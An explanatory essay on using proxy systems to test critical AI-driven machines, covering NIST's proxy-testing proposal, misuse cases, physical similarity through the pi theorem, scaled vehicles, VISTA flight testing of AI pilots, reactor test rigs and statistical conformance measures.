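The ladder runs from a household vacuum to a garden weed killer, a lawn mower and then a car. Neighbouring machines are easier to compare than distant ones, and engineers can test the first three much more freely than a car. But small differences can add up: if each machine gave a different result from the next in 10% of scenarios, the vacuum and the car could differ in as many as 30%. The steps are also very uneven. The first three machines all move at about walking pace or slower, so almost all the difference in speed is between the mower and the car. A delivery robot and a low-speed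 shuttle bus would fill part of that gap.

Laplante and colleagues do not say how closely the results must agree for a proxy to pass Phase 3. A high rate of agreement could mean very little, because most machines handle most ordinary use cases without failing. If a car fails 1% of them, a proxy that always passed would agree with the car 99% of the time but miss all of its failures. To find out whether a proxy fails when the target fails, engineers need to compare the two in scenarios where at least one of them fails, and those scenarios are often too dangerous to run on the target.

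Engineers can still run the harmless use cases on the target and reserve the dangerous ones for the proxy. Laplante and colleagues seem to intend this, since they require tests on the target in Phase 3 but only on the proxies in Phase 5. The engineers then have to assume that two systems which behave alike when everything works will still do so when something breaks.

This assumption is often false. With working cameras, a vacuum and a car may both steer round a cardboard box, so they would look similar in Phase 3. If the cameras fail, a vacuum with a bumper switch can carry on safely because it stops and turns whenever it touches something, but a car can't find its way by touch.

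Engineers can rely less on this assumption by creating some faults on the target in safe conditions. For example, they could cover the real car's camera while the car crosses an empty car park at walking pace, and cover the vacuum's camera as it drives too. If both detect the fault and stop, the engineers have compared at least part of the behaviour that matters, and only the effects of speed and traffic remain unknown.

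For some targets, such as spacecraft, engineers can't run the use cases in orbit before launch, so they would have to compare the target's parts, its design documents and the proxies with one another. Agreement between proxies is weak evidence of how the target will behave. For example, a robot vacuum and a weed-killing robot could agree perfectly in a thousand tests without either being tested at motorway speeds.

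### Misuse cases

Security engineers normally use the term "misuse case" for something a hostile person might do to a system. Laplante and colleagues use it more broadly, to include broken sensors, downtime, slow operation and misidentified obstacles. In Phase 4, engineers use criticality analysis, an existing NIST method, to look for misuse cases. They list what the proxy does and what it depends on, ask what would happen if each part failed, and rank the resulting cases by risk.

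The example lists what the weed killer needs (sensors, GPS and training data), what limits it (the weather) and what it must do (avoid obstacles and spray weeds). Laplante and colleagues derive three misuse cases from this list. The last column of the table shows what each misuse case might reveal about a car that shares some of the weed killer's software.

| Misuse case | What the weed killer does | What it might reveal about the car |
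|---|---|---|
| Failed camera | Follows its learned GPS path to the garden, then misses a weed or sprays an object, vegetable, animal or person | Whether the software notices that it has lost the image, or carries on with GPS alone |
| Failed learning component | After an attacker hacks the algorithm, avoids weeds or runs into things on purpose | Whether the same attack would get into the car |
| Failed GPS | Sprays a neighbour, or runs into a fence or a garden ornament | Whether the software checks its position against other sensors |

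A car has no sprayer, so engineers learn little about it from what the weed-killing machine sprays. They learn more from how the software responds just after the fault, such as how quickly it detects the fault and whether it stops the machine. Engineers should record these responses, and a test can be informative even if the machine hits nothing.

The ranking by risk doesn't separate the three cases as intended. Laplante and colleagues rate each one anywhere from low to high, depending on what the machine sprays or breaks. Engineers could fix this by splitting the cases by outcome. For example, a GPS failure that sends the machine into a fence would rank low, and one that makes it spray poison on a neighbour would rank high.

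A weed-killing machine that can poison the neighbours may not count as non-critical. Farms and agricultural chemicals both belong to the 16 sectors, so Phase 1 might class some of these machines as critical systems. To test navigation, though, engineers could fill the tank with water and a little dye, which would show what the machine had sprayed without changing how it drove. They could also take the blade off a lawn mower, provided that they replaced its weight. Many machines that are too dangerous to be proxies in normal use could become suitable if engineers removed a hazard that the test doesn't need.

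Starting from the proxy is harder to justify when writing misuse cases. An engineer who studies a weed killer will think of the ways weed killers go wrong, but not of black ice, a burst tyre or a child running out from behind a bus. Yet Laplante and colleagues want the proxy to cover whatever engineers can't test on the target. Engineers would do better to list those scenarios first and then ask which of them the proxy can reproduce. They could imitate the child with a ball that rolls out from behind a sofa, at least to test how the planner reacts to a sudden obstacle. They would find no good equivalent for the burst tyre, and would know that they needed another proxy for it.

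The 2022 defect catalogue by Kassab and colleagues could have helped here. They wanted engineers to start from the critical system and reproduce its likely defects in the proxy. The white paper neither uses nor cites the catalogue.

For Phase 5, Laplante and colleagues say only that engineers should test these misuse cases on each similar proxy. They don't specify how many times to run each case, what counts as a pass, or how a result on the proxy should change anyone's confidence in the target. NIST's (2024) announcement stated that the proxy's results "can then be imputed to the critical system". Laplante and colleagues are more cautious in the white paper, where they write that success depends substantially on choosing the right features to match, and that a proxy's quality may depend heavily on how its makers implemented it. The summary in NIST's publication record describes the idea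 as a suggestion, and says that applying earlier results this way would be a significant research advance if it could be done.

### Has anyone tried it?

The white paper reports no experiment. Laplante and colleagues filled in its tables to illustrate the template, without running a vacuum, a weed killer or a car. Nobody seems to have published a trial of all five phases on a real critical system since, and the white paper is the newest item on NIST's list of Laplante's publications.

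To fill in the template, engineers need to know which algorithms, training data and programming language each candidate uses, and vacuum manufacturers have little reason to tell them. *Discovering Proxy Systems to Test Critical AI Systems* (Kennedy, DeFranco and Laplante, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the NIST work, describes a way to find non-critical "software twins" from metadata (information about a program, as opposed to its source code). Engineers could use this to draw up a shortlist when the code is secret. But two programs with similar descriptions can behave very differently, so engineers would still have to test each twin against the target.

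The ladder would allow a cheap trial of the process. Engineers could treat the lawn mower as the target, use the vacuum as its proxy and work through all five phases. Then they could run every misuse case on the mower as well, with the blade off, and count how many of its failures the vacuum had predicted. If the vacuum couldn't predict the mower's failures, there would be little point in trying it as a proxy for the car, though a good result would not show that it can predict a car's failures.

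## What makes another machine physically similar enough?

Engineers who add speed to the NIST tables also need to know how speed affects the result. They can calculate this for simple mechanics, as naval architects have done since the 1870s, when William Froude towed model ships through a tank to find out how much power full-size ships would need.

*A Methodology to Identify Physical or Computational Experiment Conditions for Uncertainty Mitigation* (2024) describes three kinds of similarity between a model and the original. Geometric similarity means that the model has the same proportions as the original. Kinematic similarity means that corresponding points reach corresponding places at corresponding times, and dynamic similarity means that corresponding forces act on corresponding parts. A die-cast toy car has the right proportions, but it can't be used to study how the real car brakes,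 because braking depends on forces.

### Measuring in car lengths

A car's braking distance divided by its length is a dimensionless number, because the units cancel, and it can have the same value for a toy car and a full-sized one. In 1914 the physicist Edgar Buckingham published a theorem about such numbers. If an equation relates n physical quantities, and their units combine k basic dimensions such as mass, length and time, then it can be rewritten as an equation relating n − k dimensionless ratios. Buckingham labelled the ratios with the Greek letter pi, so engineers call this the pi theorem. Two systems that obey the same equation therefore behave alike, after rescaling, if their ratios have the same values.

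Stopping a car involves six quantities: the stopping distance d, the speed v, the reaction time t, the car's length L, gravity g, and the friction coefficient μ, which is the greatest braking force the tyres can give as a fraction of the car's weight. Their units combine only length and time, so four ratios describe the problem:

d/L, v²/(gL), t√(g/L) and μ.

The stopping formula used earlier was d = v·t + v²/(2a). If the tyres limit the braking, then a = μg, and dividing by L gives

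d/L = F·T + F²/(2μ), where F = v/√(gL) and T = t√(g/L).

Engineers call F the Froude number. Two cars with the same F, T and μ stop in the same number of car lengths, whatever their size. Mass doesn't appear, because a heavier car presses harder on the road and gets proportionally more grip.

### The car at one-tenth scale

A 1:10 scale car with equally grippy tyres has the same g and μ as the full-size car but a tenth of the length. To match the full-size car's v²/(gL), it must drive slower by a factor of √10, or about 3.16.

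| | Full-size car | 1:10 car |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.5 m | 0.45 m |
| Speed | 20 m/s | 6.3 m/s |
| Deceleration, with μ = 0.8 | 7.8 m/s² | 7.8 m/s² |
| Braking distance | 25.5 m | 2.55 m |
| Braking time | 2.55 s | 0.81 s |
| Computing delay with the same effect | 316 ms | 100 ms |

Scaling the speed by ten as well would be a serious mistake. The small car brakes from 2 m/s in 25 centimetres. A tester who multiplied that distance by ten would expect the real car to stop from 20 m/s in 2.5 metres, but it needs 25 metres.

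The delay in the last row of the table can cause the opposite error. If both cars carry the same computer, which takes 100 milliseconds to react, the small car stops in about 3.2 metres, which scales up to 31.8. The real car needs only 27.5 metres, because it takes longer to stop and 100 milliseconds is a smaller share of that time. The test would therefore raise false alarms in scenarios where the real car has between 27.5 and 31.8 metres in which to stop. To imitate the full-size car's delay, the small car would need a computer that reacts in 32 milliseconds.

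The small car is also much safer. A two-tonne car at 20 m/s has 400,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-kilogram model at 6.3 m/s has 40. *A feedback linearisation algorithm for single-track models with structural stability properties* (2020) used a 1:10 car partly so that researchers could try aggressive manoeuvres without endangering anyone. Many groups use F1TENTH cars, an open-source design that O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues presented in *F1/10* (2019). In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025), researchers drove these cars around a laboratory of 7 by 3 metres, which represents 70 by 30 metres of real road, while a projector drew the streets on the floor. A car doing 6.3 m/s would cross the room in about a second, so it suits tests of slow traffic much better than tests of motorway driving.

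### What does not shrink

The 2020 paper also justifies using a small car by the pi theorem, under which the equations for the two vehicles have identical solutions after scaling. That holds for the equations, but the theorem can't show that both cars obey them or that the list of quantities is complete.

A camera running at 30 frames a second, for instance, records 76 frames while the full-size car brakes but only 24 while the small one does, and the small car's pictures blur more because the scene sweeps past faster. If the small car's laser scanner misjudges a distance by 3 centimetres, the error is equivalent to 30 centimetres on a real road. The small tyre also rolls over the same asphalt as the large one, so the stones are ten times as big relative to the tyre, and there is little reason to expect exactly the same friction.

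Pedestrians are also hard to reproduce at small scale. A 17-centimetre doll can cross the road at a correctly scaled 0.47 m/s, but it can't hesitate or step back as a person might. *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of testbeds for automated vehicles, recommends small vehicles for early testing, which seems about right.

Sometimes the ratios conflict. How air flows around a body depends on the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the air's viscosity. To match the real car's Reynolds number, the 1:10 car would have to drive ten times as fast, at 200 m/s, but matching the Froude number requires 6.3 m/s. Air hardly affects a car braking from 20 m/s, so testers can ignore the Reynolds number. Froude could not ignore it for his ships, because both waves and water friction slowed them. He matched the waves and calculated the friction separately.

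Tyres create a similar conflict for cars. *Development of a Scaled Setup for Experimental Study* (Kumari, Ronald K. and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make a 3.8-kilogram radio-controlled truck behave like a Rivian R1T, an electric pick-up that weighs over three tonnes. The engineers moved the model's centre of gravity to the right place, and hung it from two wires and timed its swings to measure how strongly it resists turning. They wanted to study lane changes, which depend on tyre stiffness, the sideways force a tyre produces for a given angle of slip. Matching the ratio that contains stiffness meant multiplying the full-size truck's speed by 0.416, so 20 m/s became 8.3 m/s. Matching the ratio for gravity and friction would require about 6.1 m/s on a truck of that length. A swerve at the limit of grip involves both ratios, so no single speed is right for this model, though softer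 tyres or more ballast could bring the two speeds together.

Several other ratios did not match. The small motor wasted much more energy than the Rivian's, and the drivetrain had proportionally about two and a half times as much damping. Kumari and colleagues therefore compared the small truck with a simulated pick-up that had the same motor efficiency, damping and resistance to turning as the small truck. Their energy use still differed by 8 to 25%. The small truck also used more than twice as much energy per metre as the Rivian's official consumption, scaled down.

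The truck was a better proxy for the narrower question of how much lane changes add to energy use. In the study's measurements, they raised the truck's energy use per metre by 17% on one driving pattern and 19% on another, compared with 12% and 18% for the simulated pick-up. A constant waste of energy affects the measurements both with and without lane changes, so much of it cancels out. But the simulation had been altered to resemble the proxy, which made it an easier test to pass, and nobody drove a real Rivian.

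### Moving a controller from one machine to another

The pi theorem can also help engineers transfer control software between machines. In *Dimensionless Policies based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, Girard (2023) showed that a control policy, a rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does, transfers exactly between two systems whose ratios match. Engineers only have to rescale the policy's inputs and outputs, even when the policy is a black box such as a neural network.

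In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025) trained a neural network in simulation to control a real pendulum with a motor, then changed the pendulum's mass m, its length l and the motor's maximum torque. The ratio that matters most is torque/(m·g·l), which compares the motor's strength with the pull of gravity. It was 0.41 for the original pendulum, for a lighter, shorter one with a weaker motor, and for a heavier, longer one with a stronger motor. The rescaled policy lost no performance on either of the changed pendulums.

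When the ratios differed, the rescaled policy was no longer certain to be the best, but it generally did better than the original policy unchanged. The direction of the mismatch also mattered. Extra torque did no harm because the policy never used it, so an engineer might accept a target with stronger brakes than the proxy's but not one with weaker brakes.

Girard's guarantee holds only for an exact match, which real vehicles never achieve. Pascoa and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which engineers tuned a controller on a small physical car and moved it to a simulated full-size one. The controller mostly worked but needed more tuning, which Pascoa and colleagues attribute to properties of the small car that nobody could match exactly. A simulator's time step must also be matched, for the same reason as the computing delay.

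### Matching one property at a time

If a team can't match everything in one proxy, it can build several and use each to test something different. NASA does this with its Mars rovers. Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, so Curiosity, which has a mass of 899 kilograms, weighs as much on Mars as 340 kilograms would on Earth. Engineers in California built Scarecrow, a stripped-down rover of about that mass with no computer, to see how the wheels climb and slip. A second test rover carries the same computers as Curiosity, and engineers use it to rehearse commands before sending them to Mars, but it is much too heavy to show how the real rover would sink into sand.

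Scarecrow has the right weight but the wrong mass, and so the wrong inertia. Inertia has almost no effect on how Curiosity moves, because the rover drives at about 4 centimetres a second, which makes v²/(gL) roughly one ten-thousandth. The same mismatch would ruin a test of a car.

A more awkward problem is that the sand under a lightened rover still has its full Earth weight, which packs it more firmly than on Mars. Engineers at Concordia University tested a rover wheel on aircraft flying arcs that briefly reproduce Martian gravity, and measured 5 to 10% less traction than with the same load on the ground. A lightened rover that barely climbs a slope on Earth could therefore fail to climb the same slope on Mars.

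### An aircraft that imitates other aircraft

Software can also make a proxy respond to its controls as the target would. The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. When the pilot moves the stick, software calculates how another aircraft would respond, then moves the F-16's control surfaces to produce that response. According to Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight*, this software runs alongside the original flight computer without replacing it, while a safety pilot monitors the aircraft.

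Engineers have used the aircraft as a proxy for an uncrewed one since 1998. That October, according to the USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, it imitated the X-38, a prototype lifeboat for space-station crews. Engineers used the flights to check the X-38's aerodynamics and control software before a flight of the prototype, and to test what would happen if its airspeed sensors failed. They also collected data to compare with the prototype's own flights, which makes the imitation flights one half of a paired test.

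The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 and can't simulate every other aircraft, although Edwards Air Force Base's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* states that it now can. It can't hover or turn more tightly than its own wings allow, and it keeps its own fuel consumption and radar reflection. The simulation also depends on a mathematical model of the other aircraft. If that aircraft has never flown, the model comes from wind tunnels and calculation, and the X-62A will reproduce any mistake in it.

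Flight data show that even a model of the X-62A itself is imperfect. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested software that stops a pilot from breaking limits on altitude, position and load factor (the g-force the pilot feels). A human pilot flew and deliberately tried to break the limits, and the software completed all 14 tests. They had modelled the load factor N as following the command u with a lag τ:

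dN/dt = (u − N)/τ.

Under this equation, the load factor N approaches the command but never passes it, so capping the command at 4 g should keep the pilot at or below 4 g. In flight, the load factor briefly exceeded 4 g by a fraction of a g. The overshoot was harmless, but it means the equation leaves out something the real aircraft does. The lag also matters for imitation, because the X-62A can't reproduce a target that responds faster than its own controls can move.

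The aircraft is now best known for testing AI pilots. DARPA, the US military's research agency, took its AI pilots from simulated F-16s to the X-62A in less than three years, according to its article *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 AI test flights in the first half of December 2022. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode along as the AI chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

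Since then engineers have replaced more of the simulated parts of the test with real ones. In eight flights in 2026, an AI pilot intercepted a real T-38 jet 27 times using a real infrared sensor instead of the simulated target data supplied in earlier tests, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). These flights are good evidence that such software can cope with the noise and gaps in real sensor data, but weaker evidence about tactics in a drone that climbs and turns differently from an F-16.

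The X-62A is one of a kind, so the Air Force has also converted some standard F-16s. They began flying in June 2026, and an AI pilot first controlled one in July, according to AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). A human pilot sits in the cockpit and can take back control by flipping a switch (DARPA, 2026). The human pilot makes both the X-62A and the converted F-16s safer to test than a drone. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) describes AI mock dogfights within visual range as routine and longer-range combat as the next step.

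This software is meant for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The US Navy doesn't have its own yet, so it uses substitutes. In September 2025 it let AI software fly a BQM-177A, a drone normally used as a target in weapons practice, according to *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026). A year later it used an MQ-20 Avenger, a larger jet drone. Operators wrote a mission plan, sent it to the aircraft and watched it carry out the plan. For that purpose the substitute only had to accept and follow the same kind of plan, so its speed and shape hardly mattered.

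The Air Force has moved from testing proxies to testing its actual combat drones. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, reports that an F-22 pilot has directed one in flight. Engineers could now run paired tests on an F-16 and the drone.

### Reactor accidents in miniature

To test a nuclear power station's emergency cooling without breaking a main pipe on a working plant, engineers have built large test facilities with scaled-down pipes, pumps and vessels, usually with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. They can run the whole accident in these facilities, but they can't match all of the full-size plant's physical ratios at once.

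Japan's Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF) has the same height and operating pressure as a reactor, but 1/48 of the volume. Keeping the full height preserves the pressure from the weight of the water, which drives the water round the circuit when the pumps stop. It also makes events take about as long as they would in the reactor. But a vessel with the same height and 1/48 of the volume has to be narrower by a factor of √48, or about 6.9, so each litre of water touches about 6.9 times as much wall. The water therefore loses heat through the walls too quickly, or picks up too much from hot metal.

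Engineers call this kind of mismatch scaling distortion, and they measure it for each dimensionless ratio Π:

distortion = 1 − Π(facility)/Π(reactor).

A perfect match gives a distortion of zero. If everything else is equal, the ratio of heat loss through the walls to heat from the core is 6.9 times as high in a facility of this shape as in the reactor, so the distortion is −5.9. How much this matters depends on the stage of the accident. If the reactor's walls carry away 0.1% of the core's heat, the facility's walls carry away 0.7%, which is too small to matter. If the reactor's walls carry away 5%, the facility loses about a third of its heat through its walls, and the test could make the accident look much milder than it would be.

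Designers can choose which ratios to preserve. Whether steam and water separate into layers in a horizontal pipe depends on a Froude number, with the pipe's diameter in place of the car's length. To preserve this number, LSTF's designers made its main horizontal pipes shorter and wider than strict volume scaling would require. They gave up matching full power. The heaters produce 10 megawatts, about 14% of full power scaled by volume, which is enough to imitate the heat a reactor gives off after it shuts down but not its normal operation.

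Comparing facilities of different sizes shows which distortions matter. Researchers ran versions of the same accident, a small pipe break, at LSTF and three other full-height facilities: BETHSY in France, with about 1/100 of a reactor's volume, and SPES and LOBI in Italy, with about 1/430 and 1/700. By the same square-root rule, each litre of water touches 7 to 26 times as much wall as in a reactor. If a result, such as the heaters' highest temperature, stays the same across this range, the walls probably have little effect on it. If it changes steadily with size, engineers can extend the trend towards the full-size reactor, or check whether their computer model reproduces it. The comparison can't reveal a distortion that all four facilities share, such as heaters that don't swell and burst as real fuel rods can.

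A trend can also fail to hold between the largest model and the full-size system. When a large pipe breaks, steam rushing up the gap inside the reactor vessel wall can hold back the emergency water meant to run down it. Small models suggested that much of the water would be blown out through the break. Germany's Upper Plenum Test Facility reproduced this part of the vessel at full size, and more of the water got through. It ran down the side away from the break while the steam escaped on the other side. The narrow gap in a small model leaves less room for steam and water to separate in this way.

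The German facility was a much better proxy than LSTF for the path of the emergency water. But it used injected steam instead of a heated core, so unlike LSTF, it couldn't show how hot the fuel would get. Neither machine is more similar to its target overall, and the same is true of Scarecrow and the rover with the flight computers. Engineers who claim that a proxy is physically similar to its target have to name the phenomenon they mean and show that the ratios governing it match in both systems.

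## How can similarity of behaviour be measured?

Matching physical ratios can show that two machines will roll, brake or cool alike, but no ratio describes how software picks a gap in traffic. To compare software, engineers usually have to run both systems. They can then compare how the systems move, what conditions each meets, or how well each scores.

### Conformance

Conformance is a formal bound on how much the behaviour of two systems differs under the same inputs. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) defines it with a time tolerance, τ, and a value tolerance, ε. Two outputs are (τ, ε)-close if every value of each output is within ε of a value the other output takes less than τ earlier or later. The two systems conform if their outputs are this close for every starting state and every input.

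The time tolerance prevents a small delay from looking like a large error. If a car at 30 m/s does everything a tenth of a second later than its proxy, it is always three metres behind. Without a time tolerance, ε would have to be at least three metres. With τ just above 0.1 seconds, ε can be close to zero.

If two systems conform, a safety property that the proxy satisfies with enough margin also holds for the target. Suppose the proxy always keeps at least 1.2 metres from an obstacle that moves at up to 2 m/s, and the two systems' positions are (τ, ε)-close with τ = 0.1 s and ε = 0.5 m. Wherever the target is at a given moment, the proxy was within 0.5 metres of that spot less than 0.1 seconds earlier or later. The proxy was then at least 1.2 metres from the obstacle, and the obstacle can have moved at most 0.2 metres between the two moments. The target's distance from the obstacle is therefore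 at least

1.2 − 0.5 − (2 × 0.1) = 0.5 m.

If the obstacle were a car travelling at 30 m/s, the last term would be three metres, and the proxy's result would guarantee nothing. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle follows the same path in both runs, which would be false if a pedestrian stepped back from one vehicle but not the other.

The same reasoning works for more complicated requirements. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) derives rules for weakening a requirement so that, if one system satisfies the original, a conforming system must satisfy the weaker version.

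However, (τ, ε)-closeness ignores the order of events within the time tolerance. If the proxy's brakes pulse on and off ten times a second and the target's twenty times, the two brake signals are (0.1, ε)-close for any ε, because each signal is both on and off at some point within 0.1 seconds of any moment. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) uses a stricter measure, which allows engineers to stretch or compress one output's timeline but not to reorder it. Each way of stretching is scored by its biggest time shift or the biggest remaining difference in value, whichever is larger, and the distance between the outputs is the lowest possible score. Ten pulses cannot line up with twenty, so the two brake signals are far apart under this measure.

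Deshmukh and colleagues proved that requirements also carry over under this measure, but with looser limits. Suppose the proxy always brakes within 1 second of a warning and the distance between the systems is below 0.1. The target then brakes within 1.2 seconds, because its warning might come 0.1 seconds earlier than the proxy's and its braking 0.1 seconds later. The measure puts time and value on one scale, so engineers must first decide how many metres count as much as a second.

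Engineers could often check each requirement directly on the target, but Abbas and colleagues give several reasons to measure conformance as well. The best is that nobody writes down everything a complex machine should do. A car might meet every written requirement and still twitch its steering in a way no engineer would accept. If it conforms closely to a proxy that steers smoothly, large twitches are impossible.

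### Searching for the worst mismatch

The definition covers every possible input, and nobody can test them all. Abbas and colleagues treat both systems as black boxes, feed them the same inputs and use an optimizer to search for the inputs that make their outputs differ most. They found that a simple model of an automatic transmission matched a much more detailed engine model to within an ε of about 4.88, with τ at 0.5 milliseconds. This single ε covers both engine speed in revolutions per minute and road speed in miles per hour, so an engineer would probably want a separate ε for each.

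A search like this finds the largest mismatch among the inputs it tries, and the true maximum may be larger. In another experiment, Abbas and colleagues compared a model with 16 modes of operation to 15 altered versions of it. They looked for inputs that kept a version in a different mode from the original for more than half a second. For one version, 13 of 20 searches found such an input, while the other 7 used up their 500 tests without finding one. An engineer who had run only one of those 7 searches might have concluded that the two systems conformed.

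The size of a change was also a poor guide to its effect. Moving the vertical boundaries at which the model switched modes caused a mismatch in the first test, while moving the horizontal boundaries by comparable amounts caused none in 10,000 tests per version. Deshmukh and colleagues found that even two copies of the same model, solved with different numerical methods, could differ enough for one to break a requirement on how quickly the system settles. Two teams that share a simulator should therefore check that they use the same solver settings.

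### When runs vary by chance

The behaviour of real machines varies because sensors are noisy and no two sets of brakes are identical. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei et al., 2021) therefore compares how often two systems meet a requirement. It considers a family of requirements at once, such as "stop within t seconds" for every value of t. Two systems conform if their probabilities of meeting the requirement differ by less than a chosen limit c for every t.

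Testers can only estimate these probabilities. If the largest difference they observe is λ after n runs of each system, their confidence that the true difference is on the same side of c is at least about

1 − 2·exp(−n(λ − c)²).

Being 95% confident that two systems conform takes about 1,480 runs of each when the observed difference is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1. Showing that they do not conform can take far fewer. Wang and colleagues compared a detailed model of a Toyota engine with a simplified one that its makers had presented as representative. The mixture of air and fuel had to reach its working range in time. Nine samples were enough to reject conformance with 95% confidence at c = 0.1, because the detailed model usually took longer. In a lane-keeping test, however, sufficiently large neural networks did conform to the slower conventional controller they were meant to replace.

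Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, object that two systems can succeed equally often and still behave completely differently. A proxy and a target might each fail 1% of scenarios without ever failing the same one. The proxy would then give the right failure rate, but its failures would be useless for finding the target's. Qin and colleagues instead measure the distance d between the two outputs in each paired test, for example the largest gap at any moment. The systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if

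Prob(d ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Engineers can estimate ε with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. They run k paired tests, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 5%, this is the 951st distance. The distance in the next paired test has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than this value, averaged over the sets of pairs the engineers might have drawn. They do not need to know how either system works, so the method suits neural networks.

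A safety margin carries over from the proxy to the target here too. If the proxy keeps a margin of at least m in 95% of runs, and the distance between the systems stays below ε in 95% of runs, the target keeps a margin of at least m − ε in at least 90% of runs. The two 5% failure probabilities add because the runs where the proxy's margin falls below m might not be the same runs where the distance reaches ε.

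This guarantee can be correct but useless. Qin and colleagues compared two learned lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car had to stay within 2.25 metres of the centre of its lane on a sharp left turn. From 700 paired runs they obtained an ε of 1.88 metres. To guarantee that the second controller would meet the requirement, the first would have had to stay within 0.37 metres of the centre, but about 63% of the runs started further out than that. In a simpler example, the guarantee showed only that the second vehicle would miss its requirement by at most 0.41. The vehicle actually met it with 0.11 to spare, so an engineer who relied on the guarantee alone would have rejected a good controller.

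The number of paired tests also limits the method. A bound at the 95% level requires at least 19 pairs, and by the same formula, a one-in-a-million failure probability requires at least 999,999.

### Whether the tested inputs represent later ones

The guarantee from conformal prediction assumes that later scenarios come from the same distribution as the paired tests. If engineers ran the pairs in sunshine, the 95% guarantee does not apply in fog. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) shows this problem in spacecraft that estimate their position and orientation from camera images as they approach other spacecraft. The labelled images for calibration are all computer-generated, and error bounds calibrated on them lost their guarantee on real images. Many of the failures were silent, meaning that the estimated range looked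 valid but did not contain the true position and orientation. The paper proposes making the artificial images look like real ones before calibrating, which leaves their labels correct because the geometry does not change.

Qin and colleagues also give a stricter definition for inputs whose distribution is unknown, such as those chosen by an attacker. It requires the bound to hold for the worst input. To estimate the bound, engineers divide the possible inputs into a grid, run paired tests in every cell and add an allowance for the inputs between those tested. For a vehicle with two uncertain starting coordinates, Qin and colleagues used 25 cells with 650 runs each, 16,250 in total. Ten uncertain inputs with five divisions each would require almost 10 million cells.

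*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces the single ε with a simulation-gap function, which gives a separate bound for each state and command. The bound could be tight while a car drives straight and loose while it skids, so engineers would not have to apply the worst figure everywhere. However, the bound limits only the average difference over random disturbances, so a single gust of wind could still cause a larger difference. The chances of error also add up across the variables that describe the system. If the bound for each of six variables has a 1% chance of being wrong, engineers can be only 94% sure that all six hold.

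### Similarity of inputs

Engineers can also compare the conditions the two systems encounter, which doesn't require a dangerous test on the target. Laplante and colleagues suggest adapting measures from transfer learning, which compare data sets by which values appear in each and how much those values differ. They do not choose a formula. One common option is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in values needed to turn one data set into the other. If the proxy encountered pedestrians walking at 1, 1 and 2 m/s and the target encounters them at 1, 2 and 3 m/s, the distance is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67 m/s.

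The measured similarity depends on the formula. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another popular measure, is infinite between a sensor that always reads zero and one that always reads a millimetre, and Qin and colleagues point out that the same is true of any two different constant signals. The Wasserstein distance between the two sensors is one millimetre, which is much more sensible. But the Wasserstein distance is an average, so it can hide rare events. If one pedestrian in a thousand runs at 5 m/s instead of walking at 1 m/s, it grows by only 0.004 m/s, even though the runner may be the pedestrian the car hits.

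*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker, 2021) presents combinatorial coverage difference, a measure that counts combinations of conditions instead of using averages. Kuhn also co-wrote the NIST white paper. Engineers describe every scenario by a list of conditions and count the combinations that occur for the target but not for the proxy. They then divide this count by the number of combinations that occur for the target, which gives a fraction between 0 and 1.

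Here is a small example with three conditions:

| | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, test 1 | day | dry | no |
| Proxy, test 2 | day | wet | yes |
| Proxy, test 3 | night | dry | yes |
| Target, situation 1 | day | dry | no |
| Target, situation 2 | day | wet | yes |
| Target, situation 3 | night | wet | yes |

The proxy has encountered every condition that the target encounters, so the difference for single conditions is zero. The target's situations contain eight different pairs of conditions, such as "day and dry" or "wet with a pedestrian". The proxy has encountered all of them except "night and wet", so the difference for pairs is 1/8, or 12.5%. For combinations of all three conditions, it is 1/3. The missing pair shows that the proxy needs a test on a wet road at night, where reflected headlights might confuse a camera.

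The result depends on which system is compared with which. The proxy has encountered nine pairs of conditions, two of which ("night and dry" and "dry with a pedestrian") never occur for the target. Testing under conditions that the target will never encounter wastes some time but leaves no gap in the evidence.

Combinations of a few conditions matter because a few conditions are usually enough to trigger a software failure. Kuhn and colleagues at NIST had earlier studied failures in several kinds of software and found no failure that needed more than six conditions at once. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions combined. With 20 conditions that can each take five values, there are 4,750 pairs of values and about 606 million combinations of six values.

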